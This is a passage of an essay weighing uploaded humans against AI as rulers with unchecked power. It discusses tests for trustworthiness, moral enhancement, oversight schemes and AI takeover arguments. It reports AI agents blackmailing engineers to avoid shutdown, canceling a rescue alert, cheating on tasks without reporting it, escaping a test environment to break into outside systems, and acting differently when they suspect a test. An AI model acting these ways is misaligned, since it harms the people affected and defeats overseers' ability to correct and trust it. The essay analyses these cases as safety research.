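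But candidates in a laboratory have no real power, and their conduct there may not predict what they would do with it. Holden Karnofsky calls this the King Lear problem, after the Shakespeare play in which Lear decides how to divide his kingdom by asking his daughters how much they love him. Two of them flatter him, receive the kingdom, and then turn him out into a storm. Karnofsky was writing about AI systems, which might behave well only while people controlled them, but an ambitious upload would have the same reason to pass every test.

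A candidate who sincerely intends to rule well can also fail Lear's test by being corrupted later. Testers might learn to recognize a lie by looking at the software, but they could not find an intention that the candidate had not yet formed.

### Simulated power

Testers could try to solve the King Lear problem by letting a candidate believe it had already taken over the world. At 1,000 times human speed, a century of simulated rule would take about five weeks. If the candidate became a tyrant, nobody outside the simulation would suffer. This test would be far closer to the ring of Gyges than any experiment with $10 at stake, and it could reveal slow corruption as well as hidden malice.

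The simulated world would need subjects. If the cost of running a mind is proportional to its speed, as Hanson estimates, a thousand detailed people at human speed would cost as much as the one fast upload. But subjects that detailed might be able to suffer, so a failed test could have real victims. Simple puppets would avoid this, but an upload that lived among them for a century would probably notice what they were and might treat them badly because of it.

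An upload that knew about such tests would also suspect that any chance to seize power was staged. If it thought 999 of every 1,000 such chances were staged, it would gain by rebelling only if success were worth more than 999 times what it would lose by failing a test. That suspicion could restrain a ruthless upload even after its release, but it would also make ruthless uploads behave like the others during the tests. Restarting the upload and repeating the test would not help, because an upload clever enough to see through a test once would probably see through it every time. A patient upload could also govern kindly for its first thousand years in case it was still being tested.

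Even if every candidate believed the tests were real, the results would leave a lot of uncertainty. An upload that passed 1,000 different tests in a row could still have a 0.3 percent chance of failing on each occasion. At that rate, there is a 95 percent chance that it will fail at least once in the next 1,000. Tests would therefore be good at exposing people who often abuse power, but poor at ruling out that someone might do so once in a very long career.

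### The case for moral enhancement

If testers could not find anyone safe enough, they might try to make someone safer. Moral enhancement means changing a mind by training, drugs or direct editing so that it acts or is motivated better morally. The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu defended it in a 2008 paper and in *Unfit for the Future* (2012). They argue that:

1. It is easier to do great harm than great good, and technology lets ever smaller groups do great harm.
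2. Human concern for others evolved in small groups. It is strong toward family and friends, and weak toward strangers, large numbers and the distant future.
3. Moral education has improved people's behavior too slowly to keep up with technology.
4. We should therefore look for biological ways to strengthen altruism and the sense of justice, to use alongside education.

Suppose one person in a million would destroy a city if they could. The chance that a group includes at least one such person is 0.01 percent if 100 people have the means, and 63 percent if a million do. Powerful uploads would concentrate this risk, since a single upload with a bad character could do the damage and be copied.

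The philosopher John Harris objects in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2011) that people deserve no credit for doing good if they cannot do otherwise. He quotes Milton's *Paradise Lost*, in which God makes human beings "sufficient to have stood, though free to fall". Harris also doubts that stronger feelings make people better, because the same feeling can lead to good or bad acts depending on how well a person reasons. He would rather improve people's reasoning.

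Persson and Savulescu reply that someone who becomes more altruistic is as free as someone who was born that way, because both could do wrong but see strong reasons not to. They also imagine a "God Machine" that watches everyone's thoughts and changes an intention to do something terrible just before the person acts on it. People would lose the freedom to murder, but Persson and Savulescu think preventing murders could be worth that loss.

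Harris's concern for freedom carries less weight for uploaded rulers than for the general public. Nobody has a right to unchecked power, so a candidate who did not want to be changed could decline the position. Pilots accept limits on drinking for similar reasons. His doubt about feelings is harder to answer, because a ruler with more sympathy but the same judgment could do a lot of harm with good intentions.

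### What training and drugs have achieved

Psychologists have had some success with compassion training. In 2013 Helen Weng and colleagues had 41 people spend half an hour a day for two weeks either practicing compassion or learning to reinterpret upsetting events. The participants then watched one player treat another unfairly and could spend up to $5 of their own money to make the first player compensate the second. Those who had practiced compassion spent $1.14 on average, and the others spent $0.62.

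Paul Condon and colleagues tested kindness outside a game. Participants were sitting in a waiting room when a woman on crutches came in and found no free chair. Half of the 20 people who had taken an eight-week meditation course gave up their seats, compared with 3 of the 19 who were still waiting to take it. In a follow-up by the same group, 37 percent of people who had used a meditation app gave up their seats, compared with 14 percent of those who had used a brain-training program.

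All these groups were small. Ute Kreplin, Miguel Farias and Inti Brazil pooled the research in 2018 and found that meditation increased compassion only in studies where the meditation teacher was also an author, or where the comparison group did nothing. Meditation did not reduce aggression or prejudice.

Research on oxytocin, a hormone involved in childbirth and bonding, has replicated less well. In 2005 Michael Kosfeld and colleagues had men send money to a stranger, who received three times the amount and chose how much to return. Of the 29 men who had inhaled oxytocin, 45 percent sent the maximum, compared with 21 percent of the 29 who had inhaled a placebo. In 2020 Carolyn Declerck and colleagues repeated the experiment with 677 people and found no effect.

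Even the original result gave little reason to think oxytocin would improve rulers. The strangers, who had unchecked power over the money, did not return more of it when given oxytocin. Carsten De Dreu and colleagues reported in 2010 that oxytocin made men contribute more to a fund that benefited only their own group. That study was small too, but if the effect is real, the hormone might make a ruler more devoted to its friends without helping anyone else.

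MDMA (ecstasy) makes people feel warm toward others for a few hours. Matthew Kirkpatrick and colleagues gave it to 32 volunteers. A low dose made them slightly more generous to a friend, and a higher dose made them slightly more generous to a stranger. In a study of 20 men, Anthony Gabay and colleagues found that it increased cooperation with trustworthy partners but not with untrustworthy ones. Cédric Hysek and colleagues found that it increased empathy but made people worse at recognizing fear, anger and sadness in faces. An upload with the same mixture of effects might feel warmly toward the people it ruled but fail to notice that they were afraid of it.

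None of these experiments measured whether the changes would survive years in power.

### Direct access to an emulated brain

A reader commenting on *3. Uploading* suggests that researchers with "full read/write access" to an emulated brain could make an upload far more trustworthy than an unfamiliar artificial network. The reader finds the idea dystopian but would accept it if humanity's survival depended on it.

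Direct access would make better experiments possible. Declerck needed hundreds of participants because people differ so much. A researcher with an upload could edit one copy, leave an identical copy alone, and put both in the same situation. Any difference in their behavior would come from the edit. The researcher could repeat this in thousands of situations and undo an edit that caused harm. Unlike a drug, an edit would not have to wear off after a few hours.

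Researchers would still have to know what to change. They could measure how much a copy gave away, but someone may give out of love, guilt or a wish for praise, and only some of those motives would last once the copy had unchecked power. Editing a copy until it passed every test might make it kinder or just better at recognizing tests. An edit that worked on one person might also affect another quite differently. Dearnaley argues that making an upload safe enough for absolute power would be even harder than making an AI that safe, because it would also require persuading people to accept the treatment.

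### Who decides what counts as better

Nearly everyone would agree that a ruler should not enjoy cruelty, but people would agree much less about whether it should put its own country first, obey its makers, or sacrifice a few people to save many. The editors would decide these questions for everyone the upload later ruled, without having been morally enhanced themselves.

A company or government would be tempted to count obedience as an improvement. In *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) imagine a company that emulates a human brain and names the result Emma. When Emma begins to think it wrong for humans to dominate AI systems, the company deletes the belief. She may have been right, but after the edit she can no longer argue for it. The company later prepares customized versions of her for armies and totalitarian regimes.

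A project could limit this danger by publishing every proposed edit, letting unedited copies of the candidate argue against it, and making only changes that people from very different moral traditions accept. This would rule out many edits that might be good. It would also take time that a project racing against rivals might not be willing to spend.

### Whether the tests wrong the upload

Emma's makers combine brain scans from thousands of people into one mind. She is therefore not an upload of a particular person, but they treat her much as the proposals above would treat an upload. They make her believe that she has escaped, then give her apparent chances to copy herself, change her goals or exterminate her enemies. If she chooses badly, they erase her memory, adjust her brain and test her again. They also put her through betrayal and bereavement to see whether her values change. This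 stage alone lasts about 10 million subjective years before they allow her any customers.

Bradley and Saad list ten ways the company plausibly wrongs Emma: creating her for its own purposes, destroying many versions of her, making her suffer, deceiving her, brainwashing her, watching her constantly, exploiting her labor, confining her, stunting her abilities, and denying her any political voice. They think an ethical method may be possible, but argue that the company would have to answer all ten charges. In their view, even a 1 percent chance that Emma has interests like ours would be enough to require a justification.

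The company might say that Emma's life is good on the whole. Bradley and Saad reply, following the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, that having once supported a colleague's pay rise does not entitle you to punch her. The company might also say that a crueler rival will otherwise get there first. But if every company reasons this way, together they create the race they use to justify themselves.

Emma cannot consent in advance, because she becomes able to consent only after the process has begun. A human volunteer could agree before the scan to deception, distress and repeated restarts, but an upload that remembered agreeing would suspect every test. Testers could erase that memory with the volunteer's permission. The upload would then be unable to withdraw, though medical researchers normally have to let people leave a study at any time. Feygin and colleagues also ask whether a contract signed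 by the original person can bind an emulation that never signed it.

Testers could avoid some of the harm by pausing failed copies instead of deleting them, stopping a test when a copy is in severe distress, and releasing the copies into ordinary lives afterwards. They would still need some deception, because the test is useless unless a candidate believes its power is real. Such treatment is most justified if someone must hold unchecked power. If nobody has to, it would be kinder and safer not to give an upload that much power.

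### Votes, speed limits and mutual oversight

Ordinary societies divide power and make it possible to remove whoever misuses it, rather than relying on finding perfect people. Some of their methods would need changes to work on uploads.

Elections would fail quickly if every copy could vote. In a town of 10,000 voters, one upload could make 10,001 copies of itself and win every election. Shulman and Bostrom warn more generally that digital minds might have superhumanly strong claims to resources and influence. Dearnaley proposes giving each original person one vote, shared among their biological self and all their copies, so 10,000 copies would each have about a ten-thousandth of a vote. This removes the incentive to copy oneself for political gain, but it becomes unfair as the copies become more different from each other. After a few subjective centuries they might agree on nothing, and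 each would have almost no say in how it was governed.

Dearnaley would also either ban high speeds and self-copying or attach conditions to them, such as a loss of mental privacy or close supervision by an aligned AI. A speed limit would give courts and voters time to react. While its overseers slept for eight hours, an upload would have about three days to act at ten times human speed, but 11 months at 1,000 times. However, a slow ruler could employ fast advisers. Inspectors might also find speed hard to measure from outside, because a thousand slow uploads would use about as much electricity as one running a thousand times faster. Limiting the total computing power that any person and their copies controlled would probably be easier.

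Uploads could watch one another at a pace that biological people could not match. Feygin and colleagues would prefer to upload several AI safety researchers at once, in case one of them goes wrong. How much safety this adds depends on how many of them have to agree before the group can act. Suppose there are five, and each independently has a 10 percent chance of becoming corrupt:

| Number who must agree | Chance that corrupt members can act alone | Chance that corrupt members can block everything |
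|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 41% | 0.001% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.05% | 8% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

If five uploads share power and each has an independent 10 percent chance of becoming corrupt, requiring a majority for every decision cuts the risk of abuse from 10 percent under a single ruler to less than 1 percent. The calculation fails if the five become corrupt together, which might happen if holding office corrupts people or if the five are copies of one person. They might also check one another but agree to neglect biological people, who would therefore need a veto.

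Biological humans could hold such a veto despite being slower if it took effect whenever they did nothing. For example, the computers running the uploads could shut down every night unless biological officials renewed the uploads' permission to run. The officials would then not have to react quickly to a plot. At 1,000 times human speed, however, the uploads would have 2.7 subjective years between renewals to deceive the officials or find a computer outside their control.

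## Uploaded humans compared with aligned AI as holders of unchecked power

Comparing an upload with an aligned AI as rulers unfairly favors the AI, because an aligned AI is safe by definition, while an uploaded person may be good or bad. A fair comparison is between an AI that its developers tried to align and a person whom somebody chose to upload.

Uploading a person, like aligning an AI, could fail. Mineault and colleagues warn that a copied brain could behave in unintended ways if its physical details were wrong or it received different inputs. They point out that even identical twins can lead very different lives.

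The comparison also depends on whose wishes the AI follows. An AI that did exactly what one dictator wanted would be no safer for everyone else than an upload of that dictator, so it is more useful to compare uploads with an AI whose makers meant it to serve people in general.

### The case for uploads

Salamon and Shulman saw promise in uploads because human motives are familiar. Nearly everyone wants friends, comfort, respect, and safety for their children. We also have long experience of how badly people can behave, but no similar experience with the goals that AI training might produce.

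Wyeth makes a bolder argument in *Alignment as uploading with more steps* (2025). Suppose someone scans your brain and runs the copy faster than you. The copy is more capable than you, but it remembers being you, loves your family and wants to finish your projects. Wyeth suggests that this may be essentially the only way a more intelligent mind could be closely aligned with a less intelligent one. The argument has two parts, each with a weak and a strong version:

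| | Weak version | Strong version |
|---|---|---|
| Uploading is enough | A typical upload cares at least a little about its original | An upload can be almost perfectly aligned with its original |
| Uploading is necessary | It is very hard to align a smarter agent with someone unless it contains an emulation of them | It is impossible to do so perfectly |

Wyeth is confident that a typical upload would care about the person it was copied from, and thinks near-perfect alignment is possible for some people but not all. Uploading might be necessary because an AI that serves you in many situations has to predict what you would want in each one. As its predictions improve, its model of you may become a full emulation, in which case a well-aligned AI would contain an upload.

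Wyeth therefore proposes making something like an upload without scanning a brain, by training an AI to imitate one person. The danger is that predicting everything a person does may require a program smarter than that person, and a program that smart could have goals of its own. Wyeth would make the task easier by giving the AI recordings of the person's brain activity. These would get more and more out of date as training went on, so the AI would have to work out the person's decisions for itself. The AI would also start as an untrained network, so that it probably wouldn't be much smarter than the person if the method failed.

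Such an imitation would be least reliable when deciding what to do with absolute power. Nobody could record the person making that decision, so the AI would have to extrapolate from the person's ordinary life.

Wyeth also defends alignment only between one mind and one person, and doesn't believe there are "human values" for an AI to follow. An upload that ruled the world might guard its original carefully and neglect everyone else. Even the bond with the original would probably weaken over time unless the upload kept studying that person. Wyeth also concedes that running an upload 10,000 times faster than everything around it might drive it insane. Wyeth wants a world of many competing uploads, which is very different from one upload that nobody can stop.

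### Dearnaley's objection

In *3. Uploading*, Dearnaley calls it a dangerous mistake to think that uploads must be aligned with us because they have human values. Two people who want the same house are rivals because they share a desire. Dearnaley points out that caring about another person's desires as if they were your own is unusual enough to have its own name, love. We need locks and police because people are not naturally aligned with one another.

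An aligned agent, in Dearnaley's sense, wants nothing for itself and protects itself only so that it can keep helping people. Even very good parents are not that selfless. Dearnaley compares such an agent to an angel.

Dearnaley argues that uploads could still have reasons to exploit people even if they had every luxury they wanted in a virtual world. Dictators rarely step down once they are rich, and Dearnaley says they also want security, admiration, obedience, and favors for their relatives, which they have to control other people to get.

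This is a good argument against trusting an upload with unchecked power, but it does not show that an AI would be safer. Dearnaley thinks most people have a conscience and some sense of fairness, which makes them less dangerous than an AI that cares nothing for us. An aligned AI would be safer than an uploaded person, but developers who try to build one may fail.

### Whether power could corrupt an AI

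AI would have a large advantage if only humans could be corrupted by power. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued for this in *Ends Don’t Justify Means (Among Humans)* (2008). On his account, our ancestors left more descendants if they used power to benefit themselves and their families. But someone who planned this would have had to lie to win support, and people are often bad at lying. Evolution therefore favored people who sincerely believed they would rule better than the old chief, but who began to serve their own interests once they had replaced him.

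If that is right, people can't trust their feeling that they would rule well. Yudkowsky says we run on "corrupted hardware" and recommends a rule against cheating to seize power, even when doing so seems good for the tribe. An upload would be a software copy of the same hardware, so it would need the same rule.

Yudkowsky thinks power would not corrupt a well-designed AI. He writes that such corruption would be as strange as an AI bleeding, because the human tendency to be corrupted by power is a biological adaptation with its own brain circuits and would not appear in code by itself.

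The evolutionary explanation is plausible but hard to test. In many hunter-gatherer bands, members join forces against anyone who tries to dominate them, so our ancestors may have had few chances to abuse great power. The explanation may also be unnecessary, because leaders in the payoff experiments took more when they could gain more, and an agent doesn't need a special adaptation to do that. If humans stood in the way of something an AI wanted, it would also have more reason to push us aside once it could.

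Yudkowsky was also writing about an AI whose goals its designers had worked out and built in. Developers now train AI on enormous amounts of human writing, and it can pick up bad habits from that text. In tests set in fictional companies, models from Anthropic's Claude 4 family sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) concluded that this behavior came largely from the text the models learned from before their safety training. The safety training consisted mostly of conversations and included hardly any cases in which the AI acted on its own. In unfamiliar situations, the models seem to have treated their instructions as the start of a dramatic story and behaved like an AI in science fiction.

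Two of their findings support this explanation. A model misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, perhaps because the model was then playing a different character. Training on fiction about well-behaved AI reduced the misbehavior, even though the stories were not specifically about blackmail.

This shows that an AI can acquire a human-sounding vice without human ancestors. The behavior was not quite corruption by power, because the models had little power and seem to have been copying fictional machines instead of human tyrants. But an AI's training data will include accounts of Caligula as well as George Washington, and we don't know which it would imitate as a ruler.

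Training by reward could also produce some of the corruptibility that evolution produced in humans. If an AI scores higher whenever it takes control of something it was supposed to leave alone, training will strengthen that behavior. Yudkowsky's argument gives reason to think developers could avoid corruption in AI, but not that they will.

### Davidson's argument

In 2025 Tom Davidson asked whether it would be worse for an AI to take over the world or for a person to do so with the help of AI. His argument, in Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, runs as follows:

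1. People fall far short of their own moral standards. Evolution often rewarded selfishness, and so does ordinary life, because nobody can read our thoughts or watch us all the time.
2. Developers can watch an AI throughout its training and try to reward only good behavior. The average AI should therefore live up to human standards better than the average person.
3. However, average minds don't take over the world, so we have to compare the AI and the people who would.
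4. If an AI seized power, its developers' attempts to align it must have at least partly failed, and it might want something very strange.
5. A person who seized power would probably be unusually ruthless and self-obsessed, and might also be sadistic or vengeful. Developers would try not to reward either trait in an AI.
6. A very capable AI would make fewer disastrous mistakes, although a person who followed AI advice could do as well.

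Davidson leans toward thinking that an AI takeover would be less bad than a human one, but gives two reasons for doubt. A person who was completely secure might have less reason to mistreat anyone. And developers may increasingly train AI on automated tasks that reward it for results, not kindness. An AI trained that way might care about tidy code and steady progress, and use the future for things worthless to people.

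He suggests that developers could reduce this risk by changing the tasks. Instead of having an AI write software alone, they could place it in a simulated company with colleagues and customers, and sometimes grade how it treated them.

What Davidson argues about humans also applies to uploads, because uploading a cruel person would not make them kind. The one difference is that an upload would not need somebody else's AI to seize power.

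### Replies on LessWrong

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, responded to Davidson's *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* on the forum LessWrong. He thought Davidson was right only if alignment is easy. He argued that the harder alignment is, the more likely an AI is to take over, and the worse its values will probably be if it does. He also expected training that rewards results to make alignment harder.

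Another reader argued that we can learn little about a very capable AI from its good behavior in training. Whatever it wanted, it would behave well until it could take over, because it would know that bad behavior would lower its reward. Uploads pose the same King Lear problem, but people would know more about an upload from the start, since they would have a record of the original person's life before anyone offered that person power.

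AI can also learn a goal that its trainers did not intend. One reader mentioned a program that was trained to identify tumors but learned to identify the measuring rulers in the pictures instead. Davidson expects AI to care about things people would recognize, because he thinks AI and humans divide the world into similar concepts. The reader accepted that researchers could explain the mistake in a simple program, but doubted that the goals of a much more complex AI would be as easy to understand.

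The longest exchange was about extinction. One side argued that almost no competent person wants humanity to die out, and that even a tyrant usually wants something from other people, if only their fear. As long as some people survive, things might improve. The other side replied that no tyrant has ever been able to do without people. If Hitler could have replaced anyone with an AI he preferred, he might have killed nearly everybody.

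This reply is even stronger for uploads, because an upload could fill its world with copies of itself. Another LessWrong reader listed reasons to prefer Stalin to an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips: Stalin had to sleep, would eventually die, had one body that somebody could harm, and needed other people's approval. An upload might keep only the need for approval, and it might get that approval from its copies.

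Readers also disagreed about whether today's AI is kind or only playing a kind character. One said the difference is meaningless if the AI acts kindly in every relevant situation. But no one has observed it in a situation anything like having just taken over the world. The same doubt applies to people who have been kind all their lives but have never held power.

A reader suggested giving power to an AI that no longer learns, so that holding power could not gradually corrupt it. This may be an advantage over an upload, whose brain would change with every experience, though others could restore an earlier version. The advantage would shrink if the AI kept records of its decisions and acted on them, as any ruler would have to.

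### Average values among those who seize power

A worked example illustrates Davidson's point about selection. Suppose we could score how good a mind's values are. People's scores average 0, with a standard deviation of 1. AI scores average 1, but their standard deviation is 3 because we are much less sure what training will produce. Both sets of scores follow a bell curve, and only minds that score below −2 seize power.

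About 2.3 percent of people and 16 percent of AI systems would fall below that line. The average score of those that do is:

average − spread × (height of the standard bell curve at *z* ÷ share of the curve below *z*)

Here *z* is the distance from the average to the cutoff, measured in spreads. It is −2 for people and (−2 − 1) ÷ 3 = −1 for AI, which gives:

- people who seize power: 0 − 1 × (0.0540 ÷ 0.0228) = −2.4
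- AI that seizes power: 1 − 3 × (0.2420 ÷ 0.1587) = −3.6

The AI is better than people on average, but the AI that seizes power is worse than the people who do, because its scores vary more widely and a larger share of them fall far below the cutoff.

Davidson draws a graph of this kind and then explains why he doubts the cutoff. He thinks whether a mind seizes power depends mainly on how much it respects laws, property and other people's freedom, and only partly on how good its long-term goals are. Someone with excellent goals might seize power to achieve them. Developers might likewise give an AI good goals but fail to make it accept human control. In that case, we should think somewhat worse of the goals of an AI that took over, but not assume they were terrible.

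We can add this to the example. Suppose that respect for rules decides who seizes power, and that the same shares as before do so, meaning the least respectful 2.3 percent of people and 16 percent of AI systems. Let *r* be the correlation between respecting rules and having good values. The averages are then about −2.4*r* for people and 1 − 4.6*r* for AI:

| Correlation *r* | People who seize power | AI that seizes power |
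|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.4 | −3.6 |
| 0.6 | −1.4 | −1.7 |
| 0.3 | −0.7 | −0.4 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 |

The AI does better on average if the correlation is below about 0.45. The correlation could also differ between the two groups. Ruthless people tend to break rules for selfish reasons, so *r* might be 0.6 for people and 0.3 for AI, which would give averages of −1.4 for people and −0.4 for AI. All these numbers are invented, but they show that the disagreement is largely about whether an AI that refused to obey us would also have bad values.

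### If people grant the power

An upload or an AI might not have to seize power. A frightened government could hand it over during a war, for example. If willingness to seize power played no part in the choice, there would be no cutoff, and we would be comparing a random person with a random AI:

| | Person | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0 | 1 |
| Chance of scoring above 2 | 2.3% | 37% |
| Chance of scoring below −2 | 2.3% | 16% |
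| Chance of scoring below −4 | 0.003% | 5% |

The AI is now better on average but still far more likely to be terrible, so someone who mainly wanted to avoid a catastrophe would choose the person. The person's 0.003 percent chance of scoring below −4 is probably too low, though, because people's values may not follow a bell curve and power might make them worse. Yudkowsky's theory might lead us to expect that holding power would lower a person's score but not the AI's. If it lowered the person's score by 2 points, their chance of ending up below −4 would rise to 2.3 percent.

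A wide spread becomes an advantage if people can choose well. Suppose they test ten candidates of each kind, and the scores correlate at 0.5 with the candidates' real values. The best-scoring person would have a value of about 0.8 on average, and the best-scoring AI about 3.3. But ten similarly trained models might share the same faults. And if every AI had learned to pass the test whatever its values, testing would not raise the chosen AI's average above 1.

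People would also have to make sure the choice was their own. An upload that flattered or frightened a government into giving it power would in effect have seized that power.

### How AI behaved in 2026

These examples depend on how good and how varied AI values are, and researchers have some evidence about how AIs behave. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published tests of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in 11 simulated settings. In one, an agent that had to free up storage on a shared system deleted a large file that another team was using, then finished without reporting it.

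The cheating rates below come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* and, for the Claude models, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, from a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026):

| Model | Developer | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
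| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The rates differ enormously, even between models from one company, so asking how trustworthy AI is in general makes little sense. This fits the wide spread in the worked example. But the tests measured conduct rather than values, and the published rates include no human workers for comparison.

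Even GPT-6.2 Astra's low rate would add up to a 55 percent chance of cheating at least once in 100 independent tasks.

In *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, Cawley (2026) reports the view that such cheating is a warning about settings with higher stakes. An Anthropic study from August 2026 gives this view some support. It found, according to InternetUA, that models that learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misconduct. But never cheating on small tasks doesn't show that an agent would behave well when the stakes are higher, since it may only have lacked a good enough reason to cheat.

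Some misconduct has also extended beyond test environments. InternetUA reports that in July 2026 a group of OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, to look for the answers to a security test. In August, Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* reported that agents in a British evaluation had taken unauthorized actions online. Counts of such behavior are probably too low. Britain's AI Security Institute used another AI to search its test records for cheating, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* treats the results as minimum estimates because that AI may miss some cases.

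The agents that broke into Hugging Face were apparently trying to pass a test, not to rule anyone. The break-in is still a bad sign, because a ruler that pursued its task the same way could do great harm without wanting power.

### Whether good conduct carries over

Nobody can train an AI on every situation it might face as a ruler, so its good behavior would have to carry over to new ones. Kutasov and colleagues tested this by giving Claude Sonnet 4 different kinds of extra training. They then measured how often it blackmailed someone, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime in fictional scenarios:

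| Extra training | Average rate of misconduct |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Examples of an AI behaving well in similar scenarios | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also explains its values | About 3% |
| A larger set of examples with explanations | About 1% |
| Examples of an AI advising people about their own dilemmas | About 1% |

The last result is the most encouraging. In that training, the AI only advised people who could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a rule or avoiding oversight. Yet it learned to behave better when it faced a dilemma itself, using about one twenty-eighth as much text as the larger set of examples. It also did better on a broader set of safety tests. Training on scenarios like those in the test improved the AI's behavior elsewhere much less, so a low score on one test can be misleading.

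Kutasov and colleagues found that explanations helped more than examples of good behavior alone. This is roughly what we would hope for in a ruler, because someone who understands why cruelty is wrong should need fewer rules about particular cruelties. But the model may have learned only what a thoughtful AI would say, and holding a fictional office resembles the training examples much more than controlling a country would.

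Other evidence from the same company is less encouraging. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Lindsey adds that the newest models can do more reasoning without writing it down, so their written reasoning may reveal less about why they act as they do.

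Lindsey's team is developing ways to read a model's internal activity directly. Researchers could examine an upload in a similar way, but an evolved brain might be even harder to understand than a network whose training they controlled.

Hubinger is more positive about the values of existing AI. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), he imagines choosing between what Claude 3 Opus and a typical person would want if each knew more and had thought for longer. He calls it a close call and would probably pick Claude. This is one expert's opinion, and Hubinger remains very worried about future AI. He also compares Claude with only a typical person, while a careful project would try to upload someone much better.

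### Dictator games and simulated emergencies

Economists have also had AI models play the dictator game. In 2023 Philip Brookins and Jason DeBacker found that GPT-3.5 divided the money more fairly than people usually do. In 2024 Qiaozhu Mei and colleagues compared ChatGPT with people from more than 50 countries in several such games. When its behavior differed from the average person's, it was usually more generous and cooperative.

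These models are old by now, and a LessWrong reader discussing such results pointed out a more basic problem, which is that an AI has nothing to spend the money on and so loses nothing by giving it away. An AI's equal split therefore doesn't show that it is generous, even though a person who keeps $8 out of $10 may be greedy.

A better test would let the AI gain something that mattered to its goals. In 2025 Aengus Lynch and colleagues came closer to this in a study of AI agents in fictional companies. In one scenario, an executive who planned to replace the AI was trapped in a room with too little oxygen, and the AI could cancel the alert that would bring rescuers. Most of the models they tested canceled it in at least some runs. The executive could not resist, so the AI briefly had something like unchecked power over one person.

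Lynch and colleagues called the scenario extremely contrived, and they designed it to leave the AI few other ways to pursue its goal. Many people would also behave badly in a situation built to tempt them. Even so, the result counts against the idea that an AI will be kind because it lacks human instincts for revenge or domination, since an AI without those instincts could still let someone die just because that person was in the way.

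### Why nobody has observed an AI with unchecked power

Every AI that researchers have tested ran on computers that people controlled, and its developers could stop, retrain or delete it. Even the agents that broke into Hugging Face could not prevent anyone from shutting them down. An AI may behave well because it expects people to correct it or because its training has made it care about them, and these reasons are hard to tell apart while people remain in charge.

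Researchers could try to convince an AI that it had already taken over. A LessWrong reader asked whether there was any evidence that Claude 3.5 would turn nasty if fooled this way, and nobody produced any. As with a simulated takeover by an upload, the AI might not believe the test was real. In the study by Lynch and colleagues, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55 percent of runs where it said the situation was real, but in only 7 percent of runs where it said it was being tested.

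Researchers can also ask an AI how it would use power. One LessWrong reader asked Claude whether a more powerful version of itself would serve as a temporary guardian of humanity. Claude replied that it would be extremely hesitant, would want strong checks on its power, and would worry that power might corrupt its values. Good answers like these may not predict behavior, since most students in the payoff experiments also gave good answers and many of them then took other people's money.

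Sulla, Leopold II and other rulers who came close to unchecked power provide some evidence of how humans behave with it. There is no such record for AI, and we could get one only by giving an AI power that nobody could take back.
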